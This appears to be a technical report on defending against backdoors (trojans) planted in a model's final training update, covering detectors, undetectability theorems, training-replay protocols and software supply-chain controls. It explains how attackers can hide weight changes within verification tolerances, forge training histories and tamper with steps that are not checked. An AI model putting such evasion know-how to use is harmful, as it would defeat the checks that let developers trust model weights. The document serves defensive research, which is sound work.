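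The second approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from the suspected behaviour to the trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, searches for the smallest input change that leads the model to output that class. If a very small change works for one class, that class may be an attacker's target. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, particularly as the models grew, although it needs much more computing.

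Published detectors of this type still make many mistakes on small image classifiers. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) tested three of them in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, using equal numbers of clean and trojaned results, so guessing would be right half the time. Neural Cleanse was right 64% of the time, ABS 73% and FeatuRE 75%. FeatuRE did best, but it missed all ten trojans on CIFAR-10 whose trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image.

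Language models are much harder to search. If a model recognises 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. The trigger can also be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, so there may be no fixed string to find. Reese and colleagues say these problems make traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models. They also found that methods developed for images often failed on language, and that adapting them took significant work.

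White-box methods may be somewhat more promising than this suggests. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, detected trojans like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It is unclear whether probes would also work on models trained to evade them, and Lamerton and Roger didn't try white-box methods on their own models.

Even a working trigger doesn't prove that someone tampered with the model. TrojAI researchers found that models often develop "natural trojans" by learning false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these too. To distinguish an accident from an attack, the developer needs evidence of how the weights were produced.

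Removing a trojan without damaging the model is also unsolved, according to Reese and colleagues, and defenders can't be sure they have removed it completely. A simpler remedy for a final-update attack may be to go back to a checkpoint saved before the tampering and repeat the last steps with clean software.

### Comparing the model before and after an update

Pasini and colleagues propose MIST, which tests whether an update changed the model's internal activity more than normal training would. The developer needs a trusted earlier version of the model, the clean data used to train that version and a set of clean test images.

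MIST runs the test images through both versions of the model and records the values in the last convolutional layer, one of the layers that detect visual patterns, before that layer applies its non-linear function. For each class the model predicts, MIST sorts the values into a histogram, which Pasini and colleagues call a spectrum. It then calculates the distance between the old and new histograms. A classifier with ten classes gives ten distances, which together describe how the update changed the model.

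To learn what normal change looks like, MIST splits the trusted training data in half, trains a new model on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. It measures the same distances before and after this clean fine-tuning. Pasini and colleagues repeated this 15 times for each dataset to get an average for each class (μ) and a table of how the distances vary together (Σ). MIST then scores the real update's distances, x, with the formula:

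D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With a single class, D² is the square of the number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose clean updates produce an average distance of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the new update produces 0.20. That is five standard deviations above average, so D² = 25. MIST would flag this update because the threshold for one class is about 10.8. For ten classes, the threshold is about 29.6.

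MIST would flag one clean update in a thousand if the distances followed a normal distribution and their true average and variation were known. In practice, it estimates both from only 15 examples, so the real rate could be quite different.

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet-18 image classifiers with eight kinds of trojan. The triggers included visible patches, reflections, faint waves and a slight warping of the image. For each dataset, they made ten models with each trojan and apparently used the same ten clean models for every comparison.

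| Dataset | Trojaned models caught | Clean models flagged | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 98% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 95% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| CelebA (faces) | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 86% |

The average accuracy of 95% makes the method look slightly better than it is, because half of that score comes from clean models. MIST caught 286 of the 320 trojaned models, or 89%. It flagged none of the 40 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. The comparison with FeatuRE and the other detectors is also uneven, because only MIST gets a trusted earlier version of the model.

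MIST raised more false alarms when the models went through an extra round of clean fine-tuning first. It flagged six of the 40 clean models, but still caught 93% of the trojaned ones. A developer would therefore have to update the reference as the model changes. (The paper's column headings for these counts appear to be in the wrong order, but its text and average accuracies support this reading.)

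The general idea fits a final-update attack well, because the developer normally has earlier checkpoints and can make the comparison without the trigger or any poisoned data. But MIST would need changes before it could check a single update. Its score is high for unusually small distances as well as unusually large ones, so a harmless final update could look suspicious beside 15 complete fine-tuning runs. The small changes between recent checkpoints in the same run would be a better reference.

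MIST could also miss some edits. In the three-weight email filter, the trojan used a feature that was always zero in clean messages, so clean inputs would give the same internal values before and after the attack. MIST also uses values from only one layer, so the histograms would stay the same if an attacker changed only later layers and kept the predictions for clean images the same. Pasini and colleagues planted all their trojans by fine-tuning. They didn't test direct edits to the weights, or an attacker who knew about MIST and tried to keep the histograms normal.

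The results may not apply to language models either. The image classifiers had between 8 and 43 classes, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Building a separate histogram for each token would take far more data. No frontier developer could afford to train its model 15 times to learn what normal change looks like. MIST did worst on CelebA's faces, which Pasini and colleagues attribute to how much the images vary, and the text a language model handles varies far more.

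A simpler check, which might work on a model of any size, is to compare saved weights from immediately before and after the final update. Akrout and Tweed's bound implies that one Adam step at the default settings can't move a weight by more than about 7.3 times the learning rate. If a weight has moved further than Adam and any other known adjustment allow, something else must have changed it. This would catch many direct writes, although an attacker could stay within the limit by spreading the trojan over many weights.

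The check gets weaker as the checkpoints get further apart. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, each weight could legitimately move by up to 0.073, which is more than the size of many weights in a typical language model. Replaying the steps between the two checkpoints could give a much tighter limit. The check also requires the earlier checkpoint to be genuine, and the malicious software may have saved it.

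### Does tampering leave obvious traces?

As Banerjee and Aarne argue, crude changes to the weights, such as zeroing them or adding random noise, are easy to spot. A poorly prepared trojan, such as the one Gensyn added all at once, is also easy to spot.

A trojan designed to preserve normal behaviour may not show up in the loss. If it affects one test token in a million and adds 10 to the loss on that token, the average loss rises by only 0.00001, which is far too small to see on a loss curve.

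Looking for strange weights is more promising, but an attacker can prepare for that too. A check for extreme values might find OneFlip's single oversized weight. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes an earlier attack that is harder to spot. It edits the last layer of a finished face-recognition model so that a chosen person no longer matches their own photographs, or so that two people become indistinguishable. Overall accuracy stays almost the same. The attack's designers considered how an inspector might detect the edit from mathematical properties of the altered weights, then showed how to evade those tests.

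Comparing the finished model with an earlier checkpoint can reveal traces of tampering that are hard to see in the finished file alone. Lamerton and Roger trained their loyal models with LoRA adapters of rank 16, so the change to each affected block of weights is a combination of only 16 basic patterns. Ordinary training of all the weights would be unlikely to produce such a simple difference. An inspector who subtracted one checkpoint from the other might therefore notice it, unless the attacker had added small random changes to cover it up. This check is an inference from how LoRA works, and Lamerton and Roger didn't test it.

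### What the undetectability theorems prove

Better tools can't find every backdoor, because some are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide on loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then secretly tells customers which tiny changes to an application, such as to the last digits of the amount, will guarantee approval.

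Their first construction can put a backdoor in any classifier using a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. In outline, the altered model gives its normal answer unless the input contains a valid signature. Finding even one input on which the original and altered models differ would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

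This defeats an inspector who can only send the model inputs, but it isn't guaranteed to defeat one who can read the weights and might notice the mechanism that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that these backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent, so a customer can't count on fine-tuning to remove one.

The second kind of construction hides the tampering even from inspectors who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple types of model that rely on random numbers chosen before training. The attacker picks these numbers in a special way and then trains the model honestly. To tell them from truly random numbers, an inspector would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

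Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors can survive further training. Bogdanov and colleagues point out another weakness in one of the two constructions. Someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, even though it is undetectable.

Their own result applies to deeper networks and doesn't have this weakness. The model first multiplies its input x by a table of random numbers, A, which turns n input numbers into a much smaller number, m. The remaining layers, g, then process the result, so the output is g(Ax). The attacker first picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s, and then chooses A so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to any input then makes almost no difference:

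g(A(x + z)) = g(Ax + Az) ≈ g(Ax)

The attacker can therefore make two quite different inputs produce nearly the same output. Without z, finding any pair of inputs whose outputs match as closely is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The backdoored model is also statistically close to an honest one, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, the distance between them is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that reduces 10,000 numbers to 100, this is about 0.1, and the best possible test would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

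The theorem has three conditions. The first layer must be random and stay fixed throughout training. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values. Bogdanov and colleagues built a small example with pictures of clothing, which they describe as a proof of concept.

Developers normally train all the layers of a modern language model, so these models don't meet the first condition. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 extension of Goldwasser and colleagues' work that covers some language models, but it is far too inefficient to use. It also requires even untampered models to contain deliberately scrambled programs. The harm also differs from that of a typical trojan. Making two inputs look alike to the model could fool a face-recognition system, but it wouldn't make a coding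 assistant write exploitable bugs.

These theorems prove that some backdoors are undetectable, so no inspection can certify every possible model as clean. They don't show that ordinary trojans are undetectable, and MIST detected most of the ones it was tested on.

They also provide little information about tampering at the end of training. In the constructions that hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights, the attacker plants it in the random numbers chosen before training. To add Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor in the final update, an attacker would have to replace a layer that is supposed to stay fixed. Comparing the model with any genuine earlier checkpoint would reveal the change.

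## Can rerunning the last training steps expose it?

Rerunning the last step exposes a tampered final update if the checker starts from a genuine checkpoint and uses software the attacker doesn't control. The rerun produces different weights from the tampered ones, so the checker doesn't need to know the trigger. Repeating one step of a 10,000-step run takes only 0.01% of the run's computing. However, an attacker who expects this check can tamper with an earlier step. Two untampered runs also rarely match exactly, so the checker has to accept small differences, and the attacker may be able to hide a change within them. Nobody appears to have tested this check against a trojan written directly into the weights.

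### How a replay works

A training step is a calculation that anyone with the same inputs can repeat. The inputs are the weights before the step, the optimiser's stored state (for Adam, the averages m and v), the batch of examples, settings such as the learning rate, and the random seeds, which are the starting numbers from which software generates its random choices. A replay then goes as follows:

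1. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run, records the inputs to the steps between them, and publishes a hash, or checksum, of the whole record.
2. Once the trainer has committed to the record in this way, the checker chooses a segment of the run.
3. The checker loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment and recomputes the steps.
4. The checker compares the result with the checkpoint recorded at the end of the segment.
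5. The checker confirms that the file for release has the same hash as the last checkpoint in the record.

Without the fifth step, the checker could approve one set of weights while users receive another. In the three-weight email filter, an untampered last step leaves the third weight at 0. If the recorded value is 10, replaying the step reveals the change, which no test on clean messages could do.

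In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020) arranges such a record as a hash tree. The software hashes every item, then repeatedly combines and hashes the results until one hash is left, which the trainer signs. The trainer can then prove that a particular checkpoint belongs to the record without revealing the others. Berghoff requires the recomputed weights to match exactly, so he assumes that the same inputs always give the same weights.

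### Which steps to check

Replaying a whole run doubles its cost, so most proposals check only a sample. Suppose a run has m segments, the attacker alters a of them, and the checker replays v at random. By Berghoff's formula, the chance that the tampering escapes is about:

(1 − a/m)ᵛ

In a run of 10,000 steps with a checkpoint after each, a checker who replays 100 random steps has a 1% chance of catching a single altered step. A 95% chance would require replaying 9,500 steps. With 100 replays, the checker has about a 63% chance of catching an attacker who alters 100 steps, and a more than 99% chance if the attacker alters 500. Random checks would therefore work well against most of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated, which altered hundreds or thousands of updates, but would rarely catch an attacker who needs to alter only one.

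If the checker always replays the last step, it catches any clear change made there and has to recompute only one step. But an attacker who knows this can tamper with step 9,999 instead. The replay then starts from weights that already contain the trojan and repeats an honest last step, so the checker finds nothing wrong. One more honest step is very unlikely to remove the trojan. This is why Berghoff warns against fixing the choice of segments in advance.

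The checker could replay the last 1,000 steps, which would take 10% of the run's compute and force the attacker to tamper before those steps. How much this helps depends on whether a trojan written in one step would survive 1,000 untampered ones. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the learning rate is usually low by then, so it is probable that many trojans would survive.

Storage also limits how finely anyone can check the run, because it limits how often the developer can save checkpoints. With 32-bit numbers, the weights, m and v together take 12 bytes per weight, or 1.2 terabytes for a model with 100 billion weights. Saving all 10,000 steps would take 12,000 terabytes. Saving one extra checkpoint just before the last step is practical, but the developer will normally save much less often during the rest of the run.

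With checkpoints 100 steps apart, the checker has to replay a whole interval at a time. Replaying one interval in 100 still catches a single altered step 1% of the time. But if the attacker puts 100 altered steps into the same interval, the chance of catching them falls from 63% to 1% for the same amount of computing. Berghoff adds that an attacker can lie about how many steps an interval contained and use the extra steps to train on poisoned data. The checker could detect this only by replaying that interval.

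### Independent software and a genuine starting point

A replay on the same compromised software may reproduce the false update. If the malicious code overwrites the weights whenever it reaches step 10,000, the original run and the replay both end with the trojan, so their results match. The checker therefore needs an independent training stack, ideally with its own libraries, compilers and drivers. Building and maintaining a second implementation that trains the same model in the same way is expensive.

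A smaller independent check might catch the crudest version of the attack, in which the attacker changes the weights after the optimiser has finished. The optimiser's formula takes only a few lines of code, so a developer could reimplement it, give it the recorded gradient and the previous checkpoint, and see whether it produces the recorded weights. The calculation involves few long sums, so untampered results should agree very closely, and altered weights would fail the test. To pass, the attacker would have to falsify the gradient instead, and clipping and Adam limit how far a single step can move the weights. This is an inference from how optimisers work, and the main replay protocols don't check the optimiser's update separately from the gradient.

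The starting checkpoint must also be genuine. Malicious software could fake the checkpoint from before the last step, choosing weights from which one honest step produces the trojaned model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a chain of trust, in which each run's proof must include a proof for its starting weights, and so on back to the initial random weights. The checker tests those random weights statistically. For a modern language model, the chain would have to cover pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

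In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so the checker needs a record of those answers and their rewards. If malicious software has recorded false rewards, an honest replay will reproduce the resulting update and find no discrepancy. The checker would also have to recompute the rewards, which may be difficult if they came from people or from an environment that has since changed.

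### Why honest reruns disagree

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors divide long sums among many small units, and the order in which they combine the parts depends on the hardware and software.

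These differences are tiny at first but grow as training continues from slightly different weights. Jia and colleagues measured this by rerunning the training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with the same initial weights and data order. They divided the distance between the two results by the distance between two independently trained models. The ratio was about 0.001 for a single step and 0.96 for the whole run of 78,000 steps, so the full rerun ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would.

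PyTorch has settings that force some calculations to run in a fixed order. These settings reduced the ratio for the whole run to 0.57, but training required considerably more computation and accuracy fell by more than one percentage point. They didn't reduce the differences on the larger ResNet-50.

Checkers therefore replay short segments, each from a recorded checkpoint, and accept a segment if the distance between the two results is below a threshold. The threshold has to be higher than the differences between honest runs, so an attacker's change can pass if it is small enough. A small total distance doesn't guarantee a small effect, though. As with a clipped step, a change of length δ spread evenly over n weights of a linear model can shift a triggered input's score by δ × √n. With a threshold of 0.001 and a billion weights, moving each weight by about 0.00000003 can shift the score by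 about 32. Real networks aren't linear, and storing the weights in 16 bits would erase most changes this small, so the attacker would probably achieve much less.

The attacker can also use this allowance more than once. Because each replay starts from the recorded checkpoint, changes that pass in one segment become part of the starting point for the next. Over ten segments, the attacker could move the weights by up to ten times the threshold.

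A developer could replace the original weights with those the independent checker computed by rerunning the last training segment, and release those. This would remove any change hidden within the tolerance for that segment. However, the developer would have to trust the checker's software instead, and any trojan inserted before the segment would remain.

### How attackers forged training histories

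Jia and colleagues designed Proof-of-Learning mainly to let a model's owner prove they had trained it, which a thief with a copy of the weights could not do. To save computing, the checker replays only the largest few updates in each epoch. Updates from real training tend to be small, so a large jump should reveal a forged history.

Later in 2021, Zhang and colleagues, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed how to forge such a history. In the practical version, as Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) explain in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, the forger picks starting weights, draws a straight line from them to the stolen model, and records points along the line as checkpoints. The points are closer together than the checker's threshold. The forger then alters the training data so that a replay hardly moves the weights, and each replay therefore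 ends close enough to the next false checkpoint to pass.

Fang and colleagues found that this attack depends on a loose threshold. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had allowed the model to differ by 10% after 100 steps. When Fang and colleagues made both numbers about ten times smaller, the attack failed. They also developed attacks that need less computation and work at different settings. One exploits the rule that the checker replays only the largest updates. The forger includes some large, valid updates, so the checker replays those and doesn't examine the smaller false ones.

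Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet build a provably secure version, because nobody knows how to calculate the tightest threshold that honest runs will still pass. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed developing a robust version as future research.

An attacker who tampers with one update doesn't have to forge a training history, since the rest of the run is genuine. Replaying only the largest updates would also protect poorly against this attacker. Learning rates are usually low late in a run, so untampered updates there are among the smallest. The attacker could make a late update several times larger than normal and still keep it smaller than the ones the checker replays.

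Fang and colleagues suggest a threshold that shrinks with the size of the update, which would help late in a run. It defeated every attack known at the time. But the version they tested allowed the recorded and recomputed updates to differ by almost the size of the update itself, so an attacker could still add a malicious change about as large as the legitimate update.

### Checking without a full replay

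*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes Proof-of-Training-Data, a protocol for testing whether a model came from the data its trainer declares. The trainer has to derive the random seed from a hash of the dataset, so changing a single example changes the whole data order. Shumailov and colleagues' malicious code chose a convenient order, and this requirement stops a dishonest trainer from doing the same.

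The main test relies on memorisation. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen, so each checkpoint should do best on the data used just before it was saved. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the training run. The checker then replays only the segments that look suspicious.

In one experiment, Choi and colleagues joined the first part of one GPT-2 training run to the later part of another, which is similar to swapping the model during training. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the next checkpoint showed no memorisation of the earlier data. The memorisation test could not detect undisclosed extra data, but an unusually large change in the weights could reveal it. When the extra data was program code, adding only 5% was enough for this change to be detectable.

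Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet find inserted backdoors, or small changes to the weights that could create them. It is also least useful at the end of training, because memorisation seems to weaken as the learning rate falls. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which is often a language model's last training stage and where the data isn't known in advance.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, check individual steps during training. In their method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, the checker freezes the early layers of a language model and recomputes the update only for the last ones, starting with the output layer, which predicts the next token. They set the threshold from the distances between honest reruns. Verification was sometimes three times faster than training.

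Seddik and colleagues tested this on trainers who secretly used poisoned examples. In most of their models, the distance between the trainer's weights and the checker's increased noticeably when 10% of a batch was poisoned. In Llama 3.2, it increased noticeably only at 50%, unless the checker recomputed more layers. Three hidden poisoned steps produced more than three times the distance of one. They report only these relative distances, so it is unclear how often a fixed threshold would catch an attack or reject an honest step. They also assume that the trainer and the checker use identical hardware.

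The method can miss an attacker who writes to the weights directly. The checker compares only the layers it recomputes, so a change to an earlier layer would pass. The check of the next step would start from the altered weights and miss the change too. A developer worried about the final update has little reason to accept this gap, because making a complete replay of one step in 10,000 three times faster saves less than 0.01% of the run.

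### Comparing gradients on different hardware

OVIG, by Su and colleagues, lets the trainer and the checker use different hardware. The checker replays a segment and then computes two gradients on the same batch, one at its own final weights and one at the recorded weights. It sorts the differences between them by size and compares them with limits at 23 points in the ranking, so that averaging doesn't hide a few large errors. The limits are three times the largest differences Su and colleagues found between honest runs on ten kinds of graphics processor.

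Even without the safety factor of three, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps in any test. With the safety factor, the highest rate was 1.1%, when Su and colleagues applied limits from one dataset to training on another. The limits also caught every checked segment in which the trainer had skipped work or altered the input, for instance by leaving out a tenth of each batch.

Su and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows OVIG's limits and tries to change 100 chosen predictions by adding a malicious gradient to the genuine one, as strongly as those limits allow. The attack changed none of the predictions within the limits. Without any check, it changed 86% of them in the language model Qwen3-4B and all of them in the image classifier ResNet-152 and the text classifier BERT-large.

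They repeated the test with a threshold on the distance between weights, similar to the one in Proof-of-Learning. The table shows the share of chosen predictions that the attacker could still change.

| Model | 1 step per segment | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

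This is the most direct measurement of how much an attacker can do within the tolerance. The attack targeted the models' lowest-confidence predictions, which were easy to change, and did not try to plant a trigger. Even so, the results suggest that a threshold on total distance is unsafe for long segments and sometimes for a single step.

But comparing gradients can miss a trojan. The third weight in the email filter has no effect on clean messages, so setting it to 10 doesn't change the gradient on a clean batch. The trojan would stay within OVIG's limits, although anyone comparing the weights would notice it immediately.

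Su and colleagues' mathematics supports this. They show that the difference between the two gradients equals the change in the weights multiplied by the average curvature of the loss. If the loss on the checked batch is flat in the direction of the change, the difference is zero. They say that OVIG checks only for tampering visible in the gradients. Large networks probably have many nearly flat directions, so a checker should compare the weights as well as the gradients.

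The protocols differ greatly in what their designers tested.

| Protocol | Models tested | Tampering tested | Direct changes to an update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash trees | None | None | No |
| Proof-of-Learning | ResNet-20, ResNet-50 | Forged histories | No |
| Proof-of-Training-Data | GPT-2, Pythia (up to 1 billion weights) | Joined runs, false checkpoints, extra or missing data | No, apart from replaced checkpoints |
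| Proof-of-Training-Steps | Four language models (0.5 to 1.5 billion weights) | Poisoned batches, hidden steps | No |
| OVIG | Qwen3-4B, BERT-large, ResNet-152, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Shortcuts, altered inputs, malicious gradients | Yes, to gradients but not to weights |

OVIG's success rates also apply only to segments that someone checks. In the version Su and colleagues recommend, five checkers replay a random 5% of the segments, each 2,000 steps long. This adds 14.3% to the computation in their example, which trains about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights for a million steps. A trainer who alters a single segment would still escape detection 95% of the time.

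To make cheating unprofitable, OVIG requires the trainer to put down a deposit, which they lose if a check fails. The deposit in the example is about $493, which might deter a company tempted to skip some work, but a trojan could be worth far more. If an attacker values it at $1 million, Su and colleagues' formula gives a deposit of about $21 million. A deposit also doesn't deter an attack by someone else who has compromised the trainer's software, because the trainer doesn't know about it.

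### Exact replay and cryptographic proofs

If both runs rounded every number in the same way, a checker wouldn't need to tolerate any difference, and a single altered bit would reveal a mismatch. Su and colleagues compare OVIG with such a method, published by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh in 2024. In that method, the trainer records how the hardware rounded its calculations so that a checker can round the same way on different hardware.

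Su and colleagues estimate that this method adds 4.75 times as much computing as OVIG and needs about 1,149 times as much storage. In their example of a million-step run, it would need roughly 68% more computing than unchecked training, compared with OVIG's 14.3%, and about 52 tebibytes of storage, compared with 46 gibibytes. Recording only the last few steps should take a tiny fraction of those resources, so exact replay may be practical for the final update even if it isn't for the whole run.

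However, exact replay makes it harder to use independent software. Programs written separately normally add numbers in different orders, so making their results match bit for bit requires removing some of the differences between them. A developer may have to choose between an exact comparison using similar software and a looser one using software the attacker is less likely to have reached. The looser comparison is probably better against a compromised training stack, because an exact match is no evidence against tampering if both copies contain the same malicious code.

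A zero-knowledge proof of training would let a checker verify that the training followed agreed rules without repeating it or trusting the software that did it. This cryptographic proof reveals nothing else about the inputs, so the weights and training data can stay secret. If malicious code overwrote the last update, the trainer could not produce a valid proof that the recorded inputs led to the altered weights.

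Such proofs still take too much computation for routine use on large models. Choi and colleagues called cryptographic methods impractically slow in 2023, and Su and colleagues described them in 2026 as computationally demanding and difficult to deploy at scale, though neither group gives figures. Fang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to expressing training in a form that allows efficient proofs.

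Proving only the final update would take far less computing than proving a whole run. If a proof took 10,000 times as much computing as the step itself, proving the last of 10,000 steps would take as much computing as the entire run. If it took 100 times as much, the proof would add 1% to the run's computing. The final update could be one of the first steps for which these proofs become practical, but an attacker could still tamper with the step before it unless the proofs reach back to a checkpoint that the developer has good reason to trust.

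## How can the training software and the weights be protected?

A developer can make a final-update attack much harder by controlling which code runs in the training job and who can write to the saved weights. Signatures, build records and hardware checks help with this, but they mostly show where software came from and whether anyone has changed it since. They can't show whether approved code is malicious, so someone also has to read the code or check its results independently.

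### One checkpoint from training to release

Suppose a training run lasts 10,000 steps. The job applies the last update and saves a checkpoint, which the developer then quantises and deploys. The table shows what each control guarantees during this process.

| Point | Control | What it guarantees | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Code review by a second person | Nobody can change the code alone | Malicious code the reviewer doesn't recognise |
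| Before the run | Pinned versions, reproducible builds | The job runs the chosen version, compiled from the known source | Malicious code in that source |
| During the run | Attested hardware | The machine loaded the expected software | Whatever that software does |
| When the job saves | Signed provenance record | Which job produced the weights, and from what | An update that the job itself falsified |
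| In storage | Least privilege | Only a few accounts can write to the checkpoint | Misuse of those accounts |
| At deployment | Signed weights | The deployed file is the one the developer signed | Changes made before signing |
| Throughout | Tamper-proof logs | Nobody can secretly erase a recorded action | Actions that the software never recorded |

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access they need. A training job needs to create new checkpoints but not to overwrite old ones. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage for training data, and it would suit checkpoints too. Malicious code could then not alter the checkpoint from step 9,999 after it was saved, although it could still have saved a false one in the first place.

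Quantisation changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches and the developer has to sign the new file. The new record should link the quantised weights to the checkpoint they came from. Otherwise, someone could swap the model at this stage and the developer would sign the replacement.

A common way to make tampering with a log detectable is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that the hashes no longer match if someone edits or deletes an entry. Such a log can show who started the job or opened a checkpoint. It is less useful against code that alters the weights in memory, because that code doesn't have to write a log entry.

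### Controlling which code runs

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google protects its own software. A system called Binary Authorization for Borg lets only authorised programs run on Google's production machines. More than one person must approve each code change, and no one can change a job's configuration alone. A protected build system must compile the program and record which source code it used. Google introduced the system to stop malicious insiders and intruders who take over one employee's computer.

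This is the most direct defence against an employee who wants to alter the final update, but it does little against a state that controls both accounts or against malicious code in a dependency that nobody has read.

Pinning a dependency to an exact version, preferably with a hash of the file, stops a job from automatically installing a malicious new release. Pinning protected LiteLLM's official container image in this way. But it doesn't help if the developer pins a version that is already malicious.

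With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same program. The developer can compile it on two separate machines and compare the results, which exposes code that one of the machines has added. Comparing a published package with the source can also reveal additions, such as the part of the XZ backdoor that was missing from the public source. The results from the two machines would still match if both used the same compromised compiler, like the one Thompson described in 1984.

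Training software is much easier to make reproducible than a training run. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that training often involves improvised steps that nobody records in one place, and uses specialised hardware that is harder to isolate. Because restarting a run is expensive, many training libraries also let engineers load new data or code into a running job.

If the training code can change during a run, the code that applies the final update may not be the code that colleagues reviewed before the run began. A developer can close this serious gap by forbidding code changes during the run, or by requiring the same review and a new record for each change. Forbidding changes is safer but may be impractical for a run that lasts months.

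### What a signature proves

The developer signs a checkpoint by signing its hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

Training the three-weight email filter without tampering produces the weights (2, −1, 0). If an intruder changes the third weight to 10 after the developer has signed the file, the hash no longer matches and the signature check fails. If malicious code makes the same change just before the job saves the weights, the developer signs (2, −1, 10) and every later signature check passes. The signature may then help the attacker by giving people a reason to trust the file.

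A provenance record describes how a weights file was produced, including the code, the data and the account that ran the job. In 2024, Google was starting to sign such records for its models using SLSA, a framework it had developed from its internal controls. Each record ties the model to the account that trained it, so an insider can't overwrite the weights undetected. But a malicious library inside the training job runs under that same account, so the weights it changed would still get a valid record.

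Chaudhuri and colleagues say that Google's controls address nearly every risk they discuss. Those risks include backdoored training libraries, and code that changes the weights while saving or quantising a checkpoint. Their claim is too optimistic unless reviewers can recognise the malicious code.

Suppose the maintainer of a library that saves checkpoints releases a version that plants a trojan at the end of a run, and signs it with the project's real key. The developer verifies the signature and pins the version. Two machines compile the library and produce identical programs. The hardware confirms that the training machine loaded exactly this library. At step 10,000, the library alters the weights, and the developer signs the result. All the checks pass because none of them tests what the library does.

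The backdoored XZ releases that Jia Tan signed are a precedent for tampering with training software, although the backdoor had nothing to do with training models.

Provenance records are more useful after someone discovers the malicious library. The developer can search them for every model trained with that library and repair only those models. Without the records, the developer might have to distrust every model trained while the library could have been in use.

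The signing key also needs protection from the training job. If malicious code can read the key, it can sign any weights, including those of a model swapped in later. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore accept a provenance record only if it comes from a trusted, isolated system. For a training run, a separate service could hold the key and sign the checkpoint after the job finishes.

Hugging Face, the main public store of models, lets authors sign their uploads, but Chaudhuri and colleagues say few do, probably because managing the keys takes effort and signing slows down uploads. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends that organisations first sign finished models, then link the signatures into a history of each model, and finally add structured attestations and automatic rules based on them (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI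 Model Signing*, 2025).

### Training inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. It encrypts its memory, so a cloud provider that controls the operating system can't simply read the weights or change them during training. When the environment starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key tied to the chip. A customer can check this signed report, called an attestation, remotely before sending any secrets.

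The report identifies the software but doesn't assess it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, explains that the technology protects the execution environment, "not the program running inside it".

Citadel++ is a complete training system built this way. Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, designed it for organisations that want to train a model together without trusting one another. For example, a biotech company might want to train a drug-design model on several hospitals' records. The hospitals want to keep the records secret, and the company wants to keep its model and training code secret. A training session works as follows:

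1. The hospitals and the company encrypt their data, model and code, and upload them to ordinary cloud storage.
2. They check the attestation report of a key service, which runs in its own protected environment. If the report is correct, they give the service their decryption keys and the agreed settings.
3. The key service checks the reports of the machines that will do the training. It releases the keys only if those machines have loaded the right system software and settings.
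4. The machines decrypt the files and start training. The company's "data handling" code computes gradients from each hospital's records, and its "model updating" code combines them and changes the weights.

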